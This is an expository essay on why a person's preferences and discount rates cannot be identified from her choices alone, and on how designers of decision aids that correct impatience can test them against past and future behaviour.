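Actions reveal nothing about goals without a behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any rewards can fit any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person plans. For example, someone who skips every medical check-up may want to skip them, or she may want to go but always do the opposite of what she wants. The second account is absurd, but it predicts the same behaviour, and watching her in more situations wouldn't rule it out. They argue that preferring the simplest account doesn't help either, because some absurd accounts are at least as simple as the sensible one.

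They conclude that the designer has to add normative assumptions, for example that people don't systematically act against their own wishes. Few people would object to that assumption. They also point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must already share many such assumptions. But people don't agree on how much impatience is irrational, and a decision aid needs an assumption about that.

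### A skipped check-up

Suppose that going for a check-up would cost a user 10 units of benefit this year, in time and worry, and she skips it. At least two explanations fit:

- **She is impatient but cares a lot about her health.** The check-up would bring her 16 units next year, and she gives next year half weight. Going is worth −10 + 0.5 × 16 = −2 to her.
- **She is perfectly patient but cares less about her health.** The check-up would bring her only 8 units next year, which she counts in full. Going is worth −10 + 8 = −2 to her.

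Watching her for longer wouldn't help. If c is 0.5, both explanations predict that she will go about 27 percent of the time.

An aid that copies her patience would advise her to skip the check-up under either explanation. A temporally neutral aid's advice should depend on which explanation is right. If the first is right, going is worth −10 + 16 = 6 units, and the aid should recommend going. If the second is right, going is still worth −2 units, and the aid should recommend skipping it.

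A false belief could also explain her choice. She may be patient and stand to gain 16 units on average from a check-up, but think it is only half as likely to help as it really is. She would then expect to gain 8 units and skip it. In that case she needs information about check-ups, and changing the discount rate would not help her.

### Skalse and Abate's theorems

Skalse and Abate prove that measuring the user's patience separately, for example with choice lists, isn't enough to solve the problem. Suppose the designer knows that the user gives next year half weight, but not how much she dislikes check-ups. If her dislike of going is 10 units and the benefit next year is 16, going is worth −10 + 0.5 × 16 = −2 to her. If her dislike is 3 and the benefit is 2, going is also worth −2, because −3 + 0.5 × 2 = −2. A neutral aid should tell her to go in the first case, where going is worth 6 units,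 and to skip in the second, where it is worth −1.

The second set of values comes from the first by a general method, which adds some amount x to the immediate reward for going and subtracts x/D(1) from the reward one period later. Here x is 7, so the immediate reward rises from −10 to −3 and the later reward falls by 7/0.5 = 14. The two changes cancel out for her because she multiplies the later one by D(1), but not for an aid that gives next year a different weight.

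Their Theorem 9 extends this to almost any decision problem that must end within a fixed number of steps. If the aid weights the next period differently from the user, then whatever her true values are, some other values would lead her to behave in exactly the same way but would lead to different behaviour under the aid's discounting. Formally, let f(R, d) be the choice probabilities of a person with rewards R and discount function d, and let g be the same kind of model for the aid. If d₁(1) ≠ d₂(1), then for every R₁ there is an R₂ such that

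f(R₁, d₁) = f(R₂, d₁), but g(R₁, d₂) ≠ g(R₂, d₂)

If the aid discounts exponentially with a factor γ that differs from d₁(1), there is also an R₂ for which the best course of action is different. Temporal neutrality is the case γ = 1.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The problem has a finite number of situations and actions.
- The person follows a version of Boltzmann rationality, as one of the three kinds of planner in the gym example (resolute, naive or sophisticated).
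- Her actions affect the chance of reaching at least one situation before the end. "Having had the check-up" is such a situation.

Theorem 8 applies to more pairs of discount functions than Theorem 9, but it guarantees the ambiguity only in some problems. It also covers functions that agree about the next period but differ at some later delay. If d₁(t) ≠ d₂(t) for some t up to the longest possible horizon, then in at least one decision problem every R₁ has an R₂ with the property above. The best course of action under exponential discounting can also differ, unless the person already discounts exponentially at that rate.

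Theorem 9 applies whether an aid removes the present bias of the first user in the opening example or adopts temporal neutrality, since both change the weight on next year. Unlimited data on the same choices wouldn't help, because the theorems already assume that the observer knows her exact choice probabilities. But they also assume that the observer sees only her choices in a single decision problem and that her rewards could be anything, so they don't show how often a tool with other information would give the wrong advice.

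### The same problem in economics

Economists found a similar problem in dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person repeatedly picks from a few options and each choice affects her later situation. John Rust showed in 1994 that different sets of values fit data on such choices equally well. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that a researcher has to assume a discount factor, a distribution for the random influences on choice, and the utility of one reference option now and later before the data can determine the utilities of the other options.

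Any other discount factor would fit just as well, with different utilities. That includes a factor of zero, so a careful planner's choices can look just like those of someone who ignores the future. Abbring and Daljord (2018) say in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that researchers usually assume a plausible value, such as 0.95. A decision aid built on such a model would present its designer's assumption about the user's patience as a finding.

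Even procrastination may not reveal present bias, because a person may also put off a task in the hope of being less busy tomorrow. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study a task with a deadline and a cost that varies randomly from day to day. They assume the observer knows exactly how likely the person is to finish on each day if she hasn't finished already. As long as that probability never falls as the deadline approaches, any β and any δ can fit it perfectly, given a suitable distribution of daily costs. They prove this for people who fully foresee their present bias and for people who don't foresee it at all.

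One of their examples is a parking fine due within ten days, with a $5 penalty for missing the deadline. A person with no present bias and a person with a β of 0.7 can behave almost identically if their daily costs vary in different ways. Their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than one percentage point.

In another example, the person has no present bias, and the observer knows her δ and the average and spread of her daily payoffs. The observer has to guess only the shape of the payoff distribution. Several standard guesses give estimates of β between 0.56 and 0.82, so a tool could report a strong present bias in someone who has none.

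Heidhues and Strack also consider an observer who learns each day how much the person would pay to keep the task open. If the person is waiting for a better day, that amount should drop quickly as the days run out, while present bias makes it drop more slowly. With five days of answers in the same example, the observer still learns almost nothing about β. With 20 days the estimate is close if the observer knows that δ is 1, but few users would answer 20 such questions about a single task.

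### Changing the situation

Observing a person in different situations can remove some of the ambiguity. Economists often assume that something affects a person's future utility but not her present utility, which is called an exclusion restriction. Her reaction to it then shows how much she cares about the future.

Suppose a clinic offers the user a good dinner on the day of her check-up, and her chance of going rises from 27 to 73 percent. If it instead promises the same dinner a year later, her chance rises only to 50 percent. The immediate dinner multiplies the odds that she goes by about 7.4, and the later one by about 2.7. Under Boltzmann rationality, the logarithm of the odds measures value, and on that scale the later dinner has half the effect. She therefore gives enjoyment a year from now half the weight of enjoyment now, if she would enjoy the dinner equally on both dates.

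Real data are rarely so convenient. Abbring and Daljord show that one exclusion restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, if researchers rule out values very close to one. In some problems, such as deciding when to stop doing something, it gives a single value. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) showed that assuming a specific formula for utility can also give a single value, but Heidhues and Strack's estimates show the risk of assuming the wrong one.

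Even the dinners wouldn't show whether the check-up gives her a burden of 10 units and a benefit of 16, or a burden of 3 and a benefit of 2. Economists usually settle this kind of question by setting the utility of a reference option to zero. The data can't rule out that choice, but Abbring and Daljord warn that it may affect the model's predictions in new situations. An aid that changes the user's discounting relies on predictions for such a situation.

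Present bias adds a further difficulty because the designer has to separate β from δ. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that two exclusion restrictions are usually enough in principle for people who foresee their own present bias. In practice, the data give a precise estimate of the product βδ but poor estimates of the two factors. A product of 0.70 could belong to the first user in the opening example, whose β is 0.75, or to the second, who has no present bias. An aid that sets β to 1 would give these two users opposite advice, so it needs an accurate estimate of δ, which is hard to get from the data.

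This has caused problems in research on a decision much like the check-up. In 2015, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang used exclusion restrictions to study present bias in women's decisions about mammograms. Abbring and Daljord later found that Fang and Wang's proof that the method could identify these preferences was incorrect and incomplete, but Abbring and colleagues say the model may still be identified.

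### Advance choices and direct questions

Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for evidence closer to what defines present bias, such as preference reversals or a willingness to restrict one's own later choices. A decision aid can do this more easily than an economist with a fixed set of records, because it can ask the user new questions. It could ask whether she would book a check-up a year ahead, and whether she would put up with one if the benefit came this year instead of next. The table shows how she would answer under four explanations of why she skipped this year's check-up.

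| Explanation | Cost | Benefit | Books a year ahead? | Goes if the benefit comes this year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient at a steady rate (half weight for each year of delay) | 10 | 16 | No | Yes |
| Present-biased (half weight for next year, then 10 percent less for each further year) | 10 | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Patient, with less to gain | 10 | 8 | No | No |
| Impatient at a steady rate, with little at stake | 3 | 2 | No | No |

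Booking a year ahead works like a front-end delay, so present bias doesn't affect how she weighs the cost against the benefit, and her answer is what an aid that sets β to 1 would recommend. When the cost and benefit both come this year, discounting has no effect on her choice, and her answer is what a neutral aid would recommend. The aid doesn't have to work out her values from her behaviour in either case.

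The booking is informative only if she expects next year's check-up to be as burdensome and as beneficial as this year's, and if she takes the booking seriously, which a small cancellation fee would encourage. The question about an immediate benefit is harder to take seriously because she has to imagine something that real check-ups don't offer. The aid also has to describe the benefit in terms she understands, such as a month without back pain.

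Questions can also uncover false beliefs. If she says that she would go to a check-up if the benefit were as large as the aid describes, but that real check-ups never find anything, the aid should give her the relevant facts before it says anything about patience.

### Inferring beliefs and biases together

A tool that can't ask questions can still consider several explanations at once. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents an early algorithm that starts with many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and kinds of planning, and calculates how probable each one is given what a person did.

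Evans and colleagues give examples of someone walking through a small town to find a meal. If she heads for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, she probably gave in to temptation. If she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, she probably foresaw the temptation. But if the longer route passes a noodle shop that happens to be closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The researchers asked 120 people to rate explanations for such routes, in cases that left no doubt about what the walker knew, and the participants also rated temptation highest.

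In another example, the person eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. A model that leaves out time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts. The algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, which is only slightly better than even. The probability rises if the researchers assume she makes fewer random errors. The uncertainty is reasonable given only three choices, and a decision aid that reported it would give a more honest answer than one that stated only a preference.

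The algorithm gets much of its information from the routes, which show what the person set out to do as well as what she did. Medical records can also show both. A user who books check-ups and cancels them the day before provides more evidence of temptation than one who never books. But the algorithm can find only the errors its designers thought of. If the user cancels because a nurse was once rude to her, and the list of explanations contains only impatience and false beliefs about health, the algorithm will attribute the cancellation to one of those.

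### Users who are still learning

These methods also assume that the user already knows what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. How much an observer can infer about their preferences depends on how they learn.

If the observer assumes only that the user's choices get close to the best available on average, it can learn which option is best for her but not, in general, by how much. Someone who always picks the same option may love it or may like all the options equally. If the user instead follows Boltzmann rationality and her estimates of the options approach their true values, she will keep choosing worse options occasionally, and less often the worse they are. The observer can use those frequencies to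 estimate how much she values each option, and the average error shrinks over time.

An aid that changes the discount function needs this second kind of information. If it has learned only that skipping the check-up is best for the user at her present level of patience, it can't calculate whether skipping would still be best if she gave next year more weight. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner doesn't discount at all, so their results don't yet separate values from patience. Their results also rely on many repeated choices, and a user who is offered one check-up a year may have made only a few such choices by the time she needs advice.

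## How to validate a decision aid against past behaviour

A record of choices too thin to reveal a user's values can still help test an aid. In a back-test, the designer runs the aid on choices the user has already made and counts how often its output matches what she did. Every mismatch is an error if the aid is meant to predict her choices, but some may be intended if it is meant to advise her, since an aid that agreed with all her past choices could not have improved any of them. Bell and colleagues propose judging a prescriptive model by whether it helps people make better decisions, which a count of matches doesn't measure.

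### Two users and four tools

Ruth and Dan are hypothetical new users who have each made 100 choices between a smaller benefit and a larger one that arrives a period later. In 50 of the choices, the smaller benefit was immediate. In the other 50, the smaller benefit was one period away and the larger was two. Within each set, the smaller benefit ranged evenly from 50 to 100 percent of the larger one.

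Ruth has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1. She takes an immediate benefit whenever it is worth more than 70 percent of the later one, which happens 30 times, but she always waits when both benefits are delayed. Dan has a β of 1 and a δ of 0.8 per period. He takes the sooner benefit whenever it is worth more than 80 percent of the later one, which happens 20 times in each set.

| Tool | Ruth: matches | Ruth: misses (immediate, delayed) | Dan: matches | Dan: misses (immediate, delayed) |
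|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses each user's own β and δ | 100 | 0, 0 | 100 | 0, 0 |
| Sets β to 1 and keeps δ | 70 | 30, 0 | 100 | 0, 0 |
| Always says "wait" | 70 | 30, 0 | 60 | 20, 20 |
| Discounts everyone by a steady 0.85 | 70 | 15, 15 | 90 | 5, 5 |

Three of the tools match Ruth's choices 70 times, for different reasons. The second removes her present bias and the third ignores her preferences, but they give her identical advice, so only a different record, such as Dan's, can distinguish them. The tool that always advises waiting contradicts 40 of Dan's choices. In half of those cases neither benefit was immediate, so it can't have been correcting present bias. The fourth tool fits Ruth badly because it is too patient for her when a benefit is immediate and too impatient when both are delayed.

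The pattern of misses would still be visible if both users had a 10 percent chance, on every choice, of picking the option they usually reject. The tool that sets β to 1 would then miss about 29 of Ruth's immediate choices and 5 of her delayed ones, while for Dan it would miss about 5 of each kind. The tool that always outputs "wait" would miss about 21 of each kind for Dan.

### Judging a prediction

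A tool meant to predict choices should be scored by how many it predicts correctly, but the designer has to count only held-out choices, those not used to fit the model. Otherwise a model with enough adjustable parameters could score well by reproducing the choices it was fitted to. The designer might, for example, fit β and δ to 70 of Ruth's choices and predict the other 30.

The score also needs a baseline. Always guessing "wait" would be right about Ruth 70 times in 100, so a model that is right 75 times is only slightly better than that guess. If 80 of her choices had included an immediate benefit, instead of 50, the same guess would have been right only 52 times. The mix of choices in the record can therefore change a score a lot, even when the user and the tool stay the same.

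If Ruth has a 10 percent chance of making an unusual choice each time, even the best possible model would be right only 90 percent of the time. She would give the same answer twice only about 82 percent of the time, so the designer can roughly estimate the model's maximum accuracy by asking her some questions twice.

The usefulness of the test also depends on which choices the designer holds out. If she picks them at random from a record of one-year delays, a good score shows only that the model can predict other one-year choices. For an aid that will advise on pensions, she should hold out the longest delays available, because models that assign similar values to a benefit one year away can differ tenfold on a benefit ten years away.

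### Blaming every mismatch on the user

The designer of the tool that always says "wait" could defend it by saying that Ruth was wrong 30 times and Dan 40 times. If the tool had matched Dan's choices only 10 times, the designer could say that he was wrong 90 times. No record could count against a tool defended this way. The claim that someone always does the opposite of what she wants has the same defect, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can fit any behaviour.

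Independent tests for mistakes would help, but not if the designer can choose among them after seeing the mismatches. In the experiments on risk by Bernheim and colleagues, the comparison with riskless tasks implied that people were mistaken when they avoided small risks, while people's doubts about their choices implied that they were mistaken when they took them. A designer free to pick either test could justify her tool whether it steered people towards small risks or away from them.

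Bernheim and colleagues also distinguish three ways a decision can go wrong. A person may misunderstand her options or their consequences, fail to pick the option that best serves her aims, or have the wrong aims. Researchers can check for misunderstandings fairly easily. But if someone understood everything and chose well by her own aims, Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove she should have had different aims. So a designer who thinks Ruth misread the offers can ask her what she thought they were. A designer who thinks Ruth cares too much about the present has to argue for that view, because more data on her choices won't establish it.

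When researchers flag a choice as a mistake, they stop treating it as evidence of what the person values. Bernheim and colleagues therefore consider it worse to discard a sound choice than to keep a faulty one. Designers should likewise treat a mismatch between a decision aid's output and a user's past choice as evidence against the aid, unless they have a specific reason to think the user made a mistake.

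### Declaring the correction in advance

A designer can make a prescriptive tool testable by keeping the fitted model of behaviour separate from the assumptions about which parts of it are errors. These are the two parts of structural estimation, and Beshears and colleagues call the assumptions normative axioms. For Ruth, the fitted model has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, and the axiom is that only β is an error.

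Together, the two parts predict where the aid will disagree with her. It will do so only when the smaller benefit is immediate and worth between 70 and 100 percent of the larger one, and it will always be the one that favours waiting. It will never disagree with her when both benefits are delayed, and it will never disagree with Dan. If the designer writes this down first and then collects new choices, which the users make without seeing any advice, each choice has one of four results:

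| The user's choice | The model's prediction | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the advice | That it would match | Correct prediction |
| Differs from the advice | That it would differ | Correct prediction and a declared disagreement |
| Differs from the advice | That it would match | Error by the model |
| Matches the advice | That it would differ | Error by the model |

Suppose the model predicts that Ruth will disagree with the aid in 30 of her next 100 choices, and she departs from its advice in 33. The model predicted 26 of these departures and missed 7. In the other 4 cases where it predicted a disagreement, she chooses what the aid would have advised. The model is therefore wrong about 11 choices and right about 89. A designer who attributed all 33 disagreements to Ruth's present bias would have hidden the 7 that present bias can't explain. The designer may later find a reason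 for those 7, such as Ruth's liking for saving the best until last. That explanation is legitimate if the designer adds it to the model and the model then predicts the next batch of choices better.

This procedure tests the description but can't show that the axiom is right. We could specify in advance that a temporally neutral aid will overrule Dan whenever he takes a smaller benefit because it comes sooner, and this could prove correct in all 40 cases. Dan could still ask why his steady discounting should count as an error.

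If the designer defends the aid by saying that it follows users' own plans, its advice has to match the choices they make when nothing is immediate. With β set to 1, the advice matches for both users. Always advising Dan to wait contradicts 20 of those choices, so the designer can't tell him that this advice follows his own plans.

### Choices made in advance

Ruth's delayed choices show what she prefers at a distance, but if she made all 100 choices on the same day, they don't show that she ever changed her mind. Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) reports experiments that measured both people's choices on a single day and whether they later changed their minds. At least half of the participants were time-consistent, but a quarter of those gave single-day answers that looked like present bias or its opposite. About half of the people who did change their minds had shown no such pattern on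 a single day. A back-test based on one day's answers would have misjudged both of these subgroups.

It is better to ask a user in advance what she wants and to ask again when the date arrives. Beshears and colleagues point out that stated plans are useful here because people can state them at any time. A researcher can ask a diner four hours before dinner how many courses she plans to order, whereas her behaviour shows only what she orders at the table.

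But a change of plan isn't proof of inconsistency either. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, give the example of someone choosing between a healthy snack and a more filling, unhealthy one. On 80 percent of days she will prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit. On the other 20 percent she will feel bloated and prefer the healthy one by 5 units. If she has to choose a week ahead, she should pick the healthy snack:

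0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

When the day comes, she will usually want to switch to the unhealthy snack, and she will be right to. Compared with always eating the unhealthy snack, an aid that made her keep to her plan would leave her 0.2 units better off on average, while letting her decide on the day would leave her 1 unit better off.

This could explain why people in Read and van Leeuwen's well-known experiment chose the healthy snack 49 percent of the time when choosing a week ahead, but only 17 percent of the time on the day. Strack and Taubinsky show that a population with no time inconsistency could produce nearly the same figures. If 35 percent of people are like the person in the example, and the rest have the same tastes but know in advance how they will feel, 48 percent choose the healthy snack a week ahead and 20 percent choose it on the day.

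The problem is provably general. Suppose the options lie along a scale, such as how much of an income to spend this month, and a person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. An observer who knows how she ranked every option in advance can rule out time consistency only if she preferred one option to another in advance and then has the opposite preference every time the date arrives. For example, if she plans to spend half the income this month, she would have to want to spend more than half on every occasion, and people's choices are rarely that regular.

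Estimates of β are just as sensitive to assumptions. In another of their examples, a person plans to split her income equally between two months. When the first month arrives, she is equally likely to spend five-sevenths or one-third of the money on it. If we assume she learns what each month requires only when it begins, her estimated β is about 0.67. If we assume she learns it a month ahead, the estimate is 1.2, which means she favours the future. An assumption between the two gives a β of exactly 1.

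Strack and Taubinsky also describe a solution to this problem. A researcher can ask a person, both in advance and on the day, how much of a later payment she would give up to have one snack instead of the other. If her mood doesn't change how much she values that money, the snack chooser would offer amounts worth 0.2 units in advance and 0.2 units on average on the day, which would show that she is consistent. An aid could ask such questions about a repeated choice like a weekly gym visit, but hardly about retirement.

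Changes of plan carry some information about present bias. In *Revising Commitments*, Giné, Goldberg and colleagues let people in rural Malawi revise earlier decisions about when to receive income. People whom a previous survey had measured as more present-biased moved more money towards the present, as did people randomly assigned to revise closer to the first payment date. A designer can use evidence like this to judge whether a correction suits a group of users, but one user's change of plan is weak evidence that she needs it.

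### Changing an answer after an explanation

If a choice is a mistake by the user's own standards, she should want to change it once she understands why. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this idea with choices about risk. They first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Selecting a rule had real consequences, because the researchers could then use it to make a decision for that person. Participants next chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, the researchers showed them each conflict and let them change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

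People wanted to follow the six standard rules about 85 percent of the time, but those who endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. When people saw that their lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 percent and left the conflict in place in 37 percent.

The experiment also offered the opposite of each rule, such as preferring C to A after choosing A over B and B over C. People picked these absurd rules only about 10 percent of the time, so they weren't just agreeing with every rule they were shown. When they broke an absurd rule they had picked, they were more likely to drop the rule (35 percent) than to change their choices to fit it (20 percent).

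Nielsen and Rehbeck weakened this result when they repeated the test online with 500 people and one of the harder rules. After breaking the sensible rule, participants changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of cases and dropped it in 24 percent. For the rule's absurd opposite, the figures were 31 and 22 percent. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the sensible rule as to drop it, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. Some of the participants who changed their choices may have deferred to the rule without understanding it.

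In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original laboratory data for each rule separately. They found a reliable difference for only two of the six rules, where people were more willing to revise their choices for the sensible version than for the absurd one. One was the rule about A, B and C. The other was that someone who picks A from a set of three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second of these, but with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated rules, even when prompted.

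Constant discounting may be one of the complicated rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck ask whether a financial adviser could improve someone's saving by enforcing a constant discount rate, but leave the question open. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed people which of their hypothetical choices broke rules covering both risk and time, and let them reconsider. Their study is a little closer to choices over time, but it was designed to measure attitudes to risk.

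In *Financial Education and Intertemporal Choice in Adolescence*, Lührmann, Serra-Garcia and Winter (2015) found that a randomly assigned course for high-school students lowered present bias in choices with real payments. The students' choices also fitted the law of demand better, and the students more often put all the money on one date. These changes suggest that they had learned to treat the choices as investments. That approach is sensible for money, but the results don't show that the students would want an aid to apply it to their health or free time.

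A decision aid could copy the best features of Nielsen and Rehbeck's design. It could show Ruth that she waits when both benefits are delayed but not when one is immediate, and ask whether she wants to change the immediate choice, the delayed choice or neither. To check whether she is just deferring to it, the aid could occasionally offer her a bad rule, such as always taking the smaller benefit when it comes later. If she accepts the bad rule as readily as a good one, her approval of the good one is weak evidence that she agrees with it.

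Refusing to revise is ambiguous as well. Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs that people left more conflicts in place as they grew tired of the task. Beshears and colleagues cite a study in which a two-page survey taught workers about their employer's matching contributions to the retirement plan. The survey didn't get non-participants to join, although those over 59½ could withdraw the money without penalty and were turning down a certain gain. Their decision not to join surely didn't reflect a considered preference in every case.

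### Later regret

An aid could ask users later whether they wish they had chosen differently, but the answer depends heavily on when it asks. Suppose Dan takes 85 units now instead of 100 next period. He is content when he gets them. A period later the 85 units are gone, and if he cares mainly about what is still to come, he will wish he had waited. He would wish the same if the later benefit had been only 10 units, because at that point 10 units are better than a benefit he has already used up.

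A survey on the later date would favour patience whatever the amounts. The designer can reduce this problem by asking on both dates, and by asking people who waited whether they regret it. She can also include some choices in which waiting was obviously a bad deal. If users say they regret not waiting even in these choices, their answers reflect when they were asked.

Regret is more convincing when people have also acted on it. Beshears and colleagues cite figures from 2002 showing that 70 percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 percent had gone at least a day without smoking in the past year while trying to quit. Some smokers may say they want to quit because they think they ought to, but going a day without cigarettes is hard for them, so it is better evidence that they want to. The equivalent for savings would be a user who has raised her contributions more than once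 and let them lapse.

### What happened afterwards

Results that arrive at different dates need weights before anyone can add them up, so measuring results is less objective than it seems. The first user in the opening example gives next year a weight of about 0.70 and follows advice to wait for 130 units instead of taking 100 now. The advice made her 30 units better off if both years count equally, but about 9 units worse off by her own weights. An outcome test can't settle which weights to use, because the weights determine whether the advice passes.

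The length of the trial also affects which aid looks best. After one year, people who followed advice to save more for retirement will have had less to spend and no benefit yet. If the researchers compare everyone's wealth at 70, the aid that recommends the most saving will look best, even if following it meant skipping meals. Luck also affects results, so a fair trial needs a randomly chosen comparison group and many users.

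However, outcomes are a good test of an aid's factual claims. If it estimates a 60 percent chance that each of 200 people will use a gym membership, about 120 of them should use it. If it predicts that a treatment will bring a year of relief, the designer can check how long the relief lasted. Some results, such as fewer late fees for the same purchases, are also better at any discount rate.

### Assigned rates and payments described twice

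The designer can test an aid's calculations by giving it a discount rate, as the competency score in EconEvals does for language models. An aid that passes can carry out a user's wishes once she states them clearly. The test doesn't show which rate the aid will use when she doesn't state one. An aid that handles a clearly stated rate may also miss the same rate in a long account of someone's debts.

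Assigning people a discount rate is less useful, because it replaces the patience that the designer wants to learn about. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021) tested people's understanding without assigning a rate. They asked people what a delayed payment was worth to them today, and described the same payment in two ways. For example, $10 invested at 2 percent a day, compounded daily, grows to about $20.40 in 36 days. Someone who understands compound interest should value that investment the same as a promise of $20.40 in 36 days. A person's patience affects both answers equally, so any gap between them comes from misunderstanding.

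Suppose she values the promise at $16 and the investment at $12. A lesson that raises her valuation of the investment to $15 helps her, because it reduces the gap from $4 to $1. If the lesson instead raises it to $22, she looks much more patient, but the gap grows to $6 and she would overpay for investments.

Ambuehl and colleagues used this measure to compare two lessons on compound interest. Both lessons raised people's valuations of investments and their scores on a test of financial knowledge, so by the usual standards they were about equally good. But only the lesson with practice questions and feedback reduced the average gap. The lesson without practice raised valuations generally, including among people who had already been overestimating growth.

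They then made two versions of the lesson without practice. One kept the stories of small sums growing into fortunes and a remark about compound interest attributed to Einstein, but left out most of the useful content. It changed people's valuations almost as much as the full lesson did, but had almost no effect on their test scores. The other kept the useful content without the rhetoric. It raised test scores but barely changed valuations.

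An increase in users' patience is a poor measure of a decision aid's success, because a few stirring quotations could have the same effect. A designer could instead ask users to value the same payment under two different descriptions, with and without the aid's help. That would test the aid's explanations but not its discount factor, since too much or too little patience would affect both valuations.

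### Users who come to agree with the aid

Tests that rely on a user's approval can also mislead if the advice has changed what she approves of. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that, after making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A user who wasn't sure how much weight to give next year, and who waited because the aid told her to, may therefore sincerely say later that waiting was right. She might have said the same about taking the money right away if the aid had recommended that.

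*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that experiments on revising choices all involve some "education" or "preaching". A user who changes her mind may have learned something, which is the purpose of good advice, but it is hard to tell education from preaching by her answers alone.

To test how well users' approval indicates good advice, a designer can vary the advice. For offers where either choice is defensible, and with users' consent, the aid could recommend waiting to a random half and the sooner benefit to the other half, giving the best honest case for each. If 80 percent of those advised to wait and 78 percent of the others later approve of the advice, their approval mostly reflects having followed it. If the figures are 80 and 40 percent, people are probably persuaded by the merits of the case for waiting. Recording what each user wanted from the aid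 before it first advised her would also help, though her earlier view isn't automatically the better one.

### Histories that the aid has already shaped

Once people start following an aid, their choices become part of the record that the designer uses to test and refit it. Suppose Ruth has been using the tool that always recommends waiting. She follows its advice when the immediate benefit is worth less than 85 percent of the later one, and ignores it otherwise. She now waits in 35 of the 50 immediate choices instead of 20. The tool's score on her choices rises from 70 to 85, although it contains no more information about her than before.

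The new record also fits a β of 0.85 perfectly. If she has really become less present-biased, 0.85 is correct. But if she is only following the aid's advice, a designer who relied on that figure would overestimate how well she resists temptation on her own, and might drop a deposit she still needs to make herself go to the gym.

The effect on Dan is worse. Suppose he follows the same tool unless the sooner benefit is worth more than 90 percent of the later one. He now waits 80 times in 100 instead of 60, and his record fits a constant δ of 0.9. A second designer, who wants only to respect his patience, could fit her model to this record and get a perfect score in a back-test. Her aid would then present the first tool's standard as Dan's own preference. Automatic enrolment already distorts retirement records in this way.

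The simplest protection is to keep a log of what the aid advised and when, so the designer can test the model on choices the user made before she had the aid. The aid can also ask for her own choice before it shows its advice, and can stay silent on some small decisions if she agrees. These measures won't detect advice from other sources, such as a chatbot, unless the aid asks about it.

A user's unaided choices also become less useful for validation the longer she uses the aid. After ten years, Ruth may wait out of habit even when the aid gives no advice, so her unaided choices may no longer show how she would have chosen had she never used it. To estimate that, the designer needs similar people who have never used the aid, and she has to recruit them before most such people have started using one.
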